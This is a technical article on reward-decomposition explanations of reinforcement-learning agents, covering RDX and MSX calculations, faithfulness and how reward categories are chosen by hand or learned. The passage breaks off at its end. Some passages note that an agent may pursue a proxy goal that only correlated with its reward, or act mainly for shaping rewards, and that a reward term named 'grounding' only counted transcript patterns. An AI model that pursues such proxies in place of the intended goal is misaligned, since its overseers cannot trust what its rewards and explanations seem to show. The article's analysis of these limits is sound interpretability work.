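# Choosing reward categories for reward-decomposition explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

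## What a reward-decomposition explanation shows

A reward-decomposition explanation shows why a reinforcement-learning agent prefers one action to another. It splits the agent's reward into named categories, such as "fuel" and "collisions", and shows how much reward in each category the agent expects from each available action. Researchers have tried the method on video games, simulated driving, a simulated moon lander and robots that work alongside people. A person usually chooses the categories, and the explanation can use only those.

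### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state, the situation it is in, which for a delivery robot might be its position, its battery charge and the parcels on board. The agent then takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that a reward function computes from what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, so a good policy will sometimes select an action with a low immediate reward because it leads to more reward later.

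Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the average return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with good Q-values takes the action with the highest Q-value.

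Q-values help an agent choose actions but do little to explain its choices. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues describe a racing game in which the agent swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, but the Q-value of swerving is a single number that doesn't show which. They also cite an agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward function adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. The Q-value combines all of these, so an observer can see only that one action scores higher than another, which was already clear from the agent's choice.

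### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition keeps the quantities apart. The designer names a set of reward categories, C, and gives each category c its own reward function R_c, so that the categories add up to the training reward:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Each category then has a value of its own. Q_c(s, a) is the discounted future reward of category c alone that the agent can expect from action a, and these category values add up too:

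Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The second equation follows from the first because a return is a sum, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Every Q_c must refer to the same policy, the one the agent actually follows, and some ways of learning category values break that condition.

Saulières (2026) writes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that to understand a choice it is enough to look at the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise. This is imprecise, because the agent still maximises the total across all categories and may pick an action that is worse in most of them.

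### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers split rewards into components long before they used the split to explain an agent's behaviour. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learned Q-values. A central arbitrator added up the Q-values for each action and took the action with the largest sum. In some problems, a subagent could ignore much of the state, which made its learning problem smaller. They also found that the combined agent reaches the best overall policy if every subagent learns Q-values for the policy the whole agent follows, but falls short if each learns as though it alone chose the actions.

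Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) also split the reward for efficiency, in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Their design gives a neural network one output "head" for each reward category. In their test task, an agent collects five fruits, which can lie in any of ten spots on a 10 × 10 grid, and each spot is a category. The split network clearly outperformed a standard one with identical structure. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the method scored above human level. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted each category's reward to depend mainly on a few features of the state, because that makes its value easy to learn. They chose categories without regard to whether a person would find them meaningful. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) presents a more recent method that is also motivated by efficiency, which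 learns a separate value function for each reward component to train robots better.

In 2018 Erwig, Fern and colleagues put reward decomposition to a new use, explaining what a program had learned to do. In their paper, *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, a programmer labels each reward in the program, and the explanations use those labels. They demonstrated this with another fruit-collecting agent, on a grid where random lightning could kill it. They used nine categories, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. They noted that their learning problem is the same as Russell and Zimdars's, with "subagent" read as "reward category". In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues added fuller definitions and a learning rule that they proved converges to the correct category values, at least when the agent can store its values in a table. Reward decomposition has since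 become the usual way to explain a single action by its expected reward. In a literature search ending in 2024, Saulières found ten works that explain actions this way, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

### Comparing two actions

Both groups explain a choice by contrast, asking why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s. The reward difference explanation (RDX) is the list of differences in category value:

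Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂), for every category c

A positive entry is an advantage of a₁, and a negative entry is a disadvantage. The entries add up to the difference between the two Q-values.

For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between routes A and B, with three reward categories: parcels delivered, battery used and collisions. It might have learned these category values.

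| | Parcels | Battery | Collisions | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| Route B | 12 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| A minus B (the RDX) | −2 | −1 | +5 | +2 |

The totals, 6 and 4, show only that the robot prefers route A. The RDX shows that route A is worse for parcels and slightly worse for the battery, and that the robot takes it because it expects a much larger collision penalty on route B.

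Three entries are easy to take in, but ten or fifteen are not. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) cuts the list down to the entries that settle the matter. It has a positive half and a negative half. To find the positive half, add up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the categories where Δ_c is negative

MSX⁺ is then the smallest set of categories whose differences together exceed d:

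MSX⁺ = the smallest set M with Σ_(c in M) Δ_c > d

If several sets of that size qualify, MSX⁺ is the one with the largest sum. To find it, one sorts the advantages from largest to smallest and adds them until the total exceeds d. For the robot, d = 2 + 1 = 3, and the collision advantage of 5 alone exceeds d, so MSX⁺ = {collisions}.

The negative half answers a follow-up question: which disadvantages are serious enough that a₁ needs everything in MSX⁺ to overcome them? Take the sum of MSX⁺ and remove its smallest member. Juozapaitis and colleagues call what remains the just-insufficient advantage:

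v = Σ_(c in MSX⁺) Δ_c − the smallest Δ_c in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs v:

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M with Σ_(c in M) −Δ_c > v

Again, a tie goes to the set with the larger total. The robot's MSX⁺ has one member, so v = 5 − 5 = 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds zero, and parcels (2) is larger than battery (1), so MSX⁻ = {parcels}. The short explanation is therefore that the robot takes route A to avoid collisions, despite its disadvantage in parcels, with no mention of battery. Whenever MSX⁺ has a single member, MSX⁻ contains only the largest disadvantage.

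MSX⁻ can need more than one category when MSX⁺ has several members. Suppose the designer had divided collisions into "collisions with people" and "collisions with objects", with half of the 5-point advantage under each, and left the robot, the routes and the totals unchanged. Neither 2.5-point advantage alone exceeds the 3-point total disadvantage, so MSX⁺ needs both. Then v = 2.5, and neither parcels (2) nor battery (1) exceeds it alone, so MSX⁻ = {parcels, battery}.

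If a₁ is better in every category, there are no disadvantages to outweigh, so Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both halves of the MSX as empty. Read literally, the formula would still require one category, because the sum over an empty set is zero, which is not greater than zero. If every advantage is necessary, the positive half of the MSX lists them all.

How much this shortens an explanation depends on the problem. In the lightning task, Erwig and colleagues compared moving right with moving up and found four disadvantages totaling 0.20, which the three largest advantages outweighed with a total of 0.22. Against moving left, an advantage of 0.14 from one fruit outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions, one category was enough in the vast majority of cases, which is encouraging, though the result comes from one small artificial grid. The explanations are also short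 partly because they compare only two actions. Khan, Poupart and Black defined a similar notion in 2009 for planning with a perfect model of the world, but their explanations had to prove the chosen action better than all the others at once, which usually takes more reasons.

The method can reveal things its users did not expect. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied it to Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land safely. The reward includes shaping rewards, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad, which guide learning but which nobody wants for their own sake. Near the pad, the MSX consisted of shaping rewards for velocity and distance, although one would expect the danger of a crash to determine the agent's choice there. The same was true at most other decision points they examined. Because the agent landed well, its score did not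 reveal this.

### Faithfulness, and what the explanation is about

A clear explanation can still be wrong about the agent. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the agent's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore depart from the model's real process on some input.

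Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, contrast reward decomposition with saliency maps, which researchers compute after training to highlight the parts of an input that seem to have mattered. Category values are part of the agent, which adds them up and acts on the sum, so Septon and colleagues hold that the method faithfully represents the underlying decision model. This is right about the last step of the decision. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that somebody still has to check whether a method called "inherently interpretable" really is. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that researchers had taken for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

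Reward decomposition can fail a test that Jacovi and Goldberg collect from the literature, which counts a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Suppose one copy of the delivery robot has a single collision category and another has two. If both have learned correct values, they choose the same routes everywhere, but their minimal explanations differ, as the numbers above show. Because the robots behave identically, this difference must come from the list of categories. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption behind the test is sound, and the failure seems mild to the extent that both explanations are true of the robot at different levels of detail.

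It also matters what the explanation is supposed to be faithful to. Three candidates are easy to confuse.

The rewards a designer sets for training are a poor guide to what an agent will do, even when every reward value is known. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pacman, a normal pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5, and each ghost between 20 and 160, while dying subtracted 10. The agent they trained on exactly these rewards went mainly for normal pills, which earned the least, because the maze holds so many of them. To identify their agents' preferences, the researchers had to watch Q-values and actions over several full games.

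An RDX displays the agent's value estimates, which are its predictions of how much reward will follow from each action. Unlike the payment table, these estimates take into account how many pills there are and how far away they are. The estimates come from a learned function, so they can be wrong. For example, route B may be safe even though the agent predicts −6 for collisions there.

A reward-decomposition explanation also doesn't show which goal the agent's behaviour serves in new situations. If every collision in the delivery robot's training happened in a narrow corridor, the robot may have learned to avoid collisions, or it may have learned to avoid narrow corridors, a proxy goal that correlated with the reward. In the training building, both goals produce the same routes and could produce the same category values, including the −6 under "collisions". They would lead to different routes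 only in a building where the wide corridors are the crowded ones. When Septon and colleagues write that reward decomposition "reflects the intentions of an agent", they go beyond value estimates to something closer to a goal, which the bars in the chart don't support.

### The categories are an input

The calculations so far all take the reward categories as given. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say that an "explanation designer" splits the reward before the agent starts learning. Erwig and colleagues think that natural categories are often obvious to a programmer, since writing a reward function already means thinking about the separate occasions for reward. That is plausible for fruit and lightning. A language model can also choose the categories, but they are still an input to the calculations. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a model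 the Python code of an agent's reward function and a short description of the system, and asks it to rewrite the same function as separate parts, each with a concise name.

Requiring the categories to sum to the total reward does little to narrow the choice. As van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions. Adding any quantity to one category and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. The agent can keep making the same choices, and the RDX entries will still sum to the right difference. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the categories are good.

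The Lunar Lander finding depended on such a choice. The standard version of the problem already separates shaping from the rest of the reward, and Juozapaitis and colleagues divided shaping into four categories: the rocket's angle, whether its legs touch the ground, its distance from the pad and its speed. If they had counted those points under "safe landing" instead, the same agent near the same pad would have appeared to act mostly for the safe-landing reward, and the sums would still have been correct.

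## Drawing up the categories by hand

Erwig and colleagues write the categories into the program. Each statement that gives a reward also attaches a label to it, whereas a program normally passes the learner only one number per step. When the agent stands on a fruit, the program adds a pair to a list, with the agent's grid position as the label and 2 as the reward. When lightning strikes, it adds the label "Lightning Strike" and a reward of −1. The learner then goes through the list and credits each reward to its label. This takes only a few extra lines of code, and the total reward stays the same.

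Their fruit program supports their claim that natural categories are often obvious to a programmer, but it is an easy case because each reward has its own "if" statement and the label more or less repeats that statement's condition. For example, the "Lightning Strike" category receives −1 when lightning strikes and at no other time.

### Purposes and triggers

Whoever writes a reward function knows which terms it contains. Each term has a trigger, the condition under which the code adds it to the reward, and a purpose, the behaviour it is meant to encourage. People tend to name terms after the purpose rather than the trigger.

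In the highway simulator that Septon and colleagues used for one of their experiments, the name of a reward category differs slightly from what the code rewards. The Farama Foundation's *Highway*, which documents the simulator's main driving task, describes the "right lane reward" as a reward for driving in the right-most lanes. In the foundation's published code, however, if the car is steering towards a target lane, the reward depends on that lane rather than the one the car is in, so the car starts to collect the reward while it is still crossing over. This hardly matters on an empty road, but it means that the "right lane" bar is not a prediction of where the car will be.

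The gap can be much wider. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a hand-written reward with a term called "grounding", which suggests that an answer rests on evidence. The reward function received only the model's text and the correct answer, with no record of what had happened in the environment. The code therefore had to compute "grounding" by parsing tool calls and their results out of the text, so a category with that name would count patterns in a transcript.

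A category name can also cover triggers that a reader would want to keep apart. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of another driving simulator, MetaDrive, divides the reward into three parts: progress along the road, speed and "termination". The termination part contains the reward for arriving as well as the penalties for leaving the road and for hitting a vehicle or an object. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving and −5 for crashing. An action that leads to arrival one time in three and to a crash otherwise has an expected termination reward of 10/3 − 10/3 = 0. An action after which the episode never ends also has an expected termination reward of 0, so the two actions have identical termination bars even though only the first risks a crash.

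Some purposes have no reward term of their own. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that the highway simulator deliberately gives no reward for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The developers expect the agent to learn this anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time. A "safe distance" category would therefore be empty. If the agent does keep its distance, the benefit will appear in the category for crashes and in those for any other rewards it can collect by staying on the road.

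The natural way to split a reward is only partly obvious, because whoever wrote the reward knows its terms but still has to work out the right names and groupings.

### Four published splits

Published splits divide the reward by different criteria. Cliffworld, a small grid world that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, has one category for each kind of object a cell can contain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects each turn. Its categories combine the type of object with the damage done to it. Septon and colleagues used one split for the highway and another for Pacman. The highway split separates rewards by valence (positive or negative).

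| Setting | Categories | What the split follows | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffworld (Juozapaitis and colleagues) | Cliff, gold, monster, treasure | The object in the agent's cell | Which of the two treasure chests does the agent want? |
| Strategy game (Anderson and colleagues) | Six in all: one for damage and one for destruction, for each of "enemy fort", "friendly fort" and "town/city" | Object and event | Whose town does the agent expect to see damaged? |
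| Highway (Septon and colleagues) | Changing lanes, speeding up, moving to the right-most lane | Valence, with one category for each positive reward | Did the agent hold back to avoid a crash? |
| Pacman (Septon and colleagues) | Eating a normal pill, eating a power pill, eating a blue ghost, dying | Event | Does the agent expect several ghosts in a row or several single ones? |

In Cliffworld, "treasure" covers an empty chest worth 1 point and a full one worth 15, and finding either ends the episode. If moves always succeed, a treasure value above 1 must come from the full chest, so the size of the bar shows which chest the agent expects to reach. If moves sometimes slip at random, a setting Juozapaitis and colleagues also tried, a value of 1 could mean a guaranteed empty chest or a one-in-fifteen chance of the full one. A smaller problem is that their paper gives the monster's penalty as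 20 points in the text and 2 in a picture caption.

The strategy game's categories separate damaging an enemy from destroying it. In one turn the agent gained 21 points for damaging an enemy and another 100 for destroying it. But "town/city" covers both friendly and enemy towns and cities, although the agent gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses them when friends do. No category mentions tanks, which also appear in the game, or damage to the agent itself. Anderson and colleagues don't say whether damage to the agent counts under "friendly fort".

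The missing category may have affected participants' predictions in the study. At one turn the agent's own health was key to its choice, and every participant whose only explanation was the reward bars predicted that choice wrongly. This is weak evidence, because all the other groups also did worse than random guessing on that turn.

In Pacman, the first blue ghost after a power pill is worth 20, and the next three are worth 40, 80 and 160. Ignoring discounting, a "blue ghost" value of 60 could reflect two quite different plans, eating two ghosts in a row or eating one ghost after each of three power pills. Septon and colleagues also told their participants that cherries earn Pacman 100 points, but no category covers cherries. The paper's list of training rewards also omits them, so the agent may never have earned anything for cherries. In that case, the categories cover the agent's whole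 reward, and the instructions described a different reward from the one it was trained on.

Every split leaves some questions unanswered, and a coarse split may be fine in small research environments like these. The highway split, however, omits an entire kind of reward.

### Listing the reward terms

A designer can catch most of these problems by working from the reward code:

1. List every term that can change the total. Include penalties, rewards at the end of an episode, shaping rewards, and any constant or scaling that the code applies afterwards.
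2. Next to each term, write its trigger and its size, with any weight multiplied in.
3. Assign each term to exactly one category.
4. Name the category after the trigger. "Tool result appears in the text" is an uglier name than "grounding", but it is harder to misread.
5. Keep a remainder category, equal to the total reward minus all the named categories, and show it with the others.

The weights in step 2 can greatly change what an explanation shows. Pacman lost 10 points for dying, but Septon and colleagues weighted the rewards differently for each of their three agents. Their power-pill agent had a weight of 1 on power pills and 0.01 on everything else. If the weights multiply the rewards, as the paper's description suggests, that agent lost 0.1 points for dying and gained 5 for a power pill. A viewer who sees a tiny "dying" bar might conclude that the agent expects to survive, when in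 fact it is barely penalized for dying.

The remainder in step 5 always makes the categories add up, so checking the sum no longer reveals mistakes. The designer should instead look at when the remainder isn't zero. If it jumps whenever Pacman eats a cherry, the designer has found a missing term.

The highway simulator's default reward shows what the procedure can turn up. Under the default settings, a crash costs 1 point, the right-most lane earns 0.1 per step and full speed earns 0.4. The code adds these up and then rescales the sum so that −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1:

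reward = (1 + 0.1 × lane + 0.4 × speed − crash) / 1.5

Here "lane" and "speed" run from 0 to 1, and "crash" is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise. Finally, the code multiplies the result by 1 if the car is on the road and by 0 if it isn't. The full list looks like this:

| Term in the code | Trigger | Reward per step | Category name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-lane reward | Target lane is further right | 0 to 0.07 | Right-hand target lane |
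| High-speed reward | Forward speed between 20 and 30 m/s, with the maximum from 30 up | 0 to 0.27 | Speed above 20 m/s |
| Collision reward | Car has crashed | −0.67 | Crash |
| Rescaling | Every step | +0.67 | Step completed |
| On-road reward | Car is off the road | Cancels everything above | Off the road |
| Lane-change reward | None: the setting exists, but no term in the code uses it | 0 | None needed |

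The largest positive item is the constant from the rescaling, which few people would think of as a reward. A slow car in the left-most lane receives 0.67 per step, and a perfect one receives only 1. By default, the agent makes one decision per second for 40 seconds. If it crashes at step 10, it misses the constant for the remaining 30 steps, a loss of 20 points before discounting, while the crash term subtracts only 0.67. A designer who divided this reward into "lane", "speed" and "crash" would have to put the constant somewhere. If it went under "speed", that bar would mostly show reward for staying in the episode.

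The Farama Foundation justifies its rescaling by saying that shifting all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and also that negative rewards might teach an agent to crash early to stop losing points. These reasons are hard to reconcile, and the second is correct for this task because the agent can end the episode early. A constant reward per step is then an incentive to keep going, so it belongs on the list of categories.

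### The highway crash penalty

Septon and colleagues trained four highway agents with different rewards. "Fast and Furious", for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. Every agent lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the episode. They write that they used three categories because there were three kinds of positive reward.

Neither the paper nor its appendix states which of the network's three outputs, if any, included the −3 for a crash. A table in the appendix lists the rewards for each output in a test run, one output per category, and has no entry for crashes. But it also has no crash entry for an ordinary agent with a single output, so the omission isn't conclusive. The table gives each output a reward range of 0 to 1/3 after rescaling, so in that run a crash could at most have appeared as a smaller positive number. The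 code doesn't settle the question either, because for the highway the paper links only to the general simulator and a general learning library, whereas for Pacman it links to the researchers' own version. The highway agents were rewarded for changing lanes, but the simulator's current code gives no such reward, so it can't be exactly what the researchers ran.

To see why the placement matters, suppose an agent is behind a slow car and can either speed up or hold its speed. Speeding up carries a 10% chance of an immediate crash, which subtracts 3 points and ends the episode. If it doesn't crash, its expected reward is 4 points from lane changes, 10 from speed and 1 from the right-most lane. Holding its speed carries no risk of an immediate crash, and the expected rewards from the same sources are 4, 8.4 and 1. Neither choice leads to a later crash.

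The category values for speeding up are then 3.6, 9.0 and 0.9, which total 13.2 after the crash penalty of −0.3. Holding speed is worth 13.4, so the agent holds its speed. The table shows how the RDX for holding speed over speeding up depends on where the designer counts the penalty.

| Where the −3 goes | Lane changes | Speed | Right-most lane | Crash | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A category of its own | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
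| Left off the chart | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| One third to each category | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | – | +0.2 |
| All of it under speed | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | – | +0.2 |
| All of it under every category | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 | – | +0.8 |

If the designer leaves the penalty off the chart, the bars make the action the agent rejected look better than the one it chose. This is the least dangerous mistake, because anyone who adds up the bars will notice it. Counting the full penalty three times also gives the wrong sum, because a crash then subtracts 9 points instead of 3.

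The third and fourth rows are worse because their sums are exactly right. With a separate crash category, the disadvantage of holding speed is 0.6, and lane changes and crash are both needed to outweigh it, so the MSX⁺ is {lane changes, crash}. With the crash penalty divided in three, the MSX⁺ is {lane changes, right-most lane}. With the whole penalty under speed, it is {lane changes}. The agent and its choice are the same in all three cases, and it would have sped up without the penalty, yet two of the three short explanations leave out crashing.

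The −3 may also have reached none of the three outputs during training. In that case, the agent never learned from it, because an agent of this kind chooses by adding up its outputs. It would value speeding up at 13.5 and holding speed at 13.4, so it would speed up. The bars would be faithful to this agent, but it would not be the agent the paper describes.

Even a separate crash category shows only part of the reward lost through crashes. In the example, the 10% crash risk lowers the expected total reward by 0.3 points in penalties and 1.5 points in rewards that the agent can no longer collect. The 1.5 points are spread over the three positive categories. Similarly, lightning in the fruit task deducts 1 point and ends the game, so most of the loss can appear under fruit. This split is arithmetically correct, but a small crash bar doesn't mean that crashes have little effect on the agent's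 expected reward.

Septon and colleagues understandably set the crash penalty apart, because it was the same for all four agents and they wanted to know whether people could tell which positive rewards each agent preferred. The bars helped with that, but they didn't ask participants about crashes. He, Yuan and colleagues (2019) had already divided a driving reward into three parts "besides the big penalty for collision" in *Multi-Reward Architecture based Reinforcement Learning for Highway Driving Policies*. Their aim was to train a better driver, whereas a person who wants an explanation would often ask about the big penalty first.

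### Who chooses the categories now

Choosing categories by hand still seems to be normal, although the evidence is a few papers rather than a count. Saulières's survey covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has changed since.

In applied work, designers often reuse the terms of their reward formula as categories. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, trained agents to adjust video settings on a wireless network. Their reward was a weighted sum of the share of packets delivered, the delay and a data-rate ratio. They used these three terms as categories and found that packet delivery contributed most to good performance. Erwig and colleagues' claim holds up well here, since each term is a measurement named for what it measures.

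Language models have started to do some of this work. *TalkToAgent* uses one to divide up existing reward code. In *RDA* (2026), a model that handles both images and text writes the reward itself, with one component for each sub-task, such as walking to a package or pushing it.

Septon and colleagues suggest asking users for the categories instead, so that they match how users already think about the task. That would probably make the charts easier to read. But users think in terms of purposes even more than programmers do, and many would ask for a category like "safe distance", which the highway simulator doesn't reward. Someone would still have to check the reward code and tell them when a category isn't rewarded.

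## Letting an algorithm or a language model propose the split

Sometimes a designer has no list of reward terms to work from, as when a video game reports only a score and not what each point was for. Some researchers have written programs that learn the categories from the total reward, and others have asked a language model to divide up the reward code. A program that learns from the total needs some criterion besides the parts adding up correctly, since infinitely many splits add up to the same reward.

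### Rewards an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, chose independence as the criterion: an agent that pursues one category should collect as little as possible from the others. Write U(i, j) for the discounted reward in category i that an agent collects when it follows the best policy for category j. The score of a split, averaged over starting states, is then

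score = Σ_i U(i, i) − Σ_(i≠j) U(i, j)

The first sum is high if every category contains reward that an agent can get, so empty categories lower it. The second sum subtracts the reward the agent gets from categories it isn't pursuing.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Suppose the delivery robot has time to visit only one of a building's two wings. Each wing has a single corridor, where the robot collects a parcel worth 10 points and a letter worth 4. Ignoring discounting, three possible splits score as follows.

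| Split | Reward from the category pursued | Reward from the other category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels and letters | 10 + 4 | 4 + 10 | 0 |
| Half of every reward in each category | 7 + 7 | 7 + 7 | 0 |
| East wing and west wing | 14 + 14 | 0 + 0 | 28 |

Splitting the reward into parcels and letters scores no better than cutting every reward in half, because the robot always collects the two together. Splitting it by wing gets the highest score possible with two categories, but the resulting explanation is just "the robot goes east because it expects reward in the east".

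Grimm and Singh find a high-scoring split by training a neural network that takes in a state and outputs one share per category. The shares add up to 1, and the network multiplies the reward by them, so the categories always sum to the total. A separate learner finds a policy for each category. The program then runs all the policies from the same starting states, measures how much of each category's reward they collect and adjusts the shares to raise the score. The designer must choose the number of categories in advance. The program must also be able to return the environment to a chosen state many times, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical with a physical robot.

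Grimm and Singh first tested the program on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four categories, it gave each corner its own, and with two it divided the grid into halves. Some runs went wrong early and put all four corners into one category, even though the score is meant to discourage this. They reduced the problem by giving more weight to the category with the least reward, and in all their experiments they kept the best-scoring of four runs.

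They then tried the Atari games Pacman, Seaquest and Assault with between two and eight categories. The network almost always assigned each reward to a single category, which makes the assignment rule clear. But when they plotted the position of the player (in Assault, the player's laser) at each reward, the categories mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen, like the east wing and west wing in the earlier example. In Pacman, a bar for such a category would show roughly where the agent expects to score, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether it is after pills or ghosts.

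Grimm and Singh also clipped all Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, so a reward of 10 points counted the same as one of 200, and any penalty would have counted as zero. Their experiments therefore don't show how the method would treat penalties, such as one for crashing.

### Learning the split during ordinary training

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to reset the environment. Their agent has two or three "channels", each of which predicts a probability distribution over its own part of the future reward. The agent combines these into a distribution for the total, just as one can calculate the odds for the sum of two dice from the odds for each die. It learns by comparing this combined distribution with the total reward it receives. The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, which the researchers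 acknowledge is usually false, but they found that this assumption worked better than modelling the dependence.

If the channels only had to add up to the total reward, they could be identical halves of it, so training includes a second objective. The program finds the action with the highest expected reward in each of two channels. Training then pushes apart the agent's predictions of total reward for those two actions. In effect, the best actions for different channels should have different consequences.

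The agent learned faster than Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on the six Atari games the researchers tried, which is evidence that the split helps learning. The evidence that people can make sense of the split comes mainly from Seaquest, in which a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers. One channel accounted for most of the reward near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers, and the other for most of the reward from sharks. When the shark channel alone chose the actions, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen.

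However, the method has no explicit rule for assigning rewards to channels. The channels predict future reward, and Lin and colleagues work backwards from those predictions to find how much of each immediate reward belongs to each channel. They call the resulting category rewards "arbitrary" and use them only for visualisation. A designer could draw the bars but would have no rule to inspect to see what each one includes.

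### Categories that depend on different things

In *RD2* (2020), the same six researchers, Lin, Yang and colleagues, tried another criterion, based on the information needed to predict each category's reward. Their example is a small grid world in which the agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. Predicting the treasure reward requires knowing where the agent and the treasure are, but nothing about the monster. In all the splits below, the category rewards sum to the total reward.

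| First category | Second category | Needed for the first | Needed for the second | Objects needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster | Treasure | Agent, monster | Agent, treasure | 4 |
| Half of everything | Half of everything | All three | All three | 6 |
| Everything | Nothing | All three | None | 3 |
| Monster and half the treasure | Half the treasure | All three | Agent, treasure | 5 |

The researchers measure information with entropy, which the number of objects roughly approximates. Their first principle is to keep the total as small as possible. On its own, this would select the split into "everything" and "nothing", which needs only three objects. Their second principle therefore rules out any split in which one category's information is contained in another's, which eliminates every row except the first.

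For each category, a network learns a mask that hides part of the state, and it predicts the category's reward from the rest. Training pushes the predictions to add up to the true reward and the masks to be small and different from each other. On the grid, the network recovered the monster and treasure rewards from the total alone. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, the total reward was 0, but the network still predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. Grimm and Singh's network couldn't do this because it gives each category a share of the total, and any share of zero is zero.

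The results on Atari are less clean. In Gopher, the farmer earns 0.15 points (after rescaling) for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. Lin and colleagues report that one channel covers the ground and the other the gopher. In the examples they show, filling a hole adds 0.11 or 0.12 to the ground channel, but catching a gopher adds 0.21 or 0.24 to the same channel. If the farmer caught one gopher for every hole he filled, about two thirds of the "ground" bar would come from gophers.

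Gopher doesn't need a learned split, because the change in the score shows which event occurred. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) lists 80 points for a gopher and 20 for a hole. Since the right split is known, the game is a good test of learned splits. They would be most useful where no such list exists, but there the designer can't check them against one.

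### Causal state distillation

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use masks for explanation rather than faster learning. Besides the category values, they want to show which parts of the state each category depends on. They set three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** what a mask leaves visible must be enough to predict that category's reward. A second form of the requirement says it must also be enough to choose good actions.
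- **Sparsity:** each mask should leave as little visible as possible.
- **Orthogonality:** what different masks leave visible should have as little information in common as possible.

They also alter the game images during training so that the network learns to ignore the on-screen score. They had found that in an ordinary reward-decomposition agent, a saliency map for the "ground" value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward rather than causing it.

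Of the two versions of Lu and colleagues' method, only R-Mask proposes a split. It receives only the total reward and the number of categories, and learns to predict category rewards that add up to the total. It then uses these predictions to train category values, which can depend on the full state. Q-Mask needs the true category rewards from the start, so it adds detail to a split that somebody has already made. It learns category values from the masked state, so the agent has to act on what the masks leave visible. Lu and colleagues leave learning the split jointly with such an agent for future work, because poor masks lead to a poor policy, which generates poor data for learning the masks.

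The requirements make a difference. When the researchers trained a network to predict category rewards with only the total reward as a guide, its saliency maps for Gopher highlighted irrelevant things such as a passing bird, whereas R-Mask's masks covered the farmer, the gopher and the ground.

Tidier masks can leave out things the agent uses, though. The researchers measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. For R-Mask, this was 85% in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements, the Ms. Pac-Man figure was 88%, but those masks hid very little. The orthogonality results are hard to interpret because higher scores are better according to a table caption but worse according to the text. Either way, the requirements improved the score in one game and worsened it in the other.

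The monster-and-treasure grid shows a more serious problem. These are R-Mask's predictions in a state where the treasure is to the agent's right and the monster to its left:

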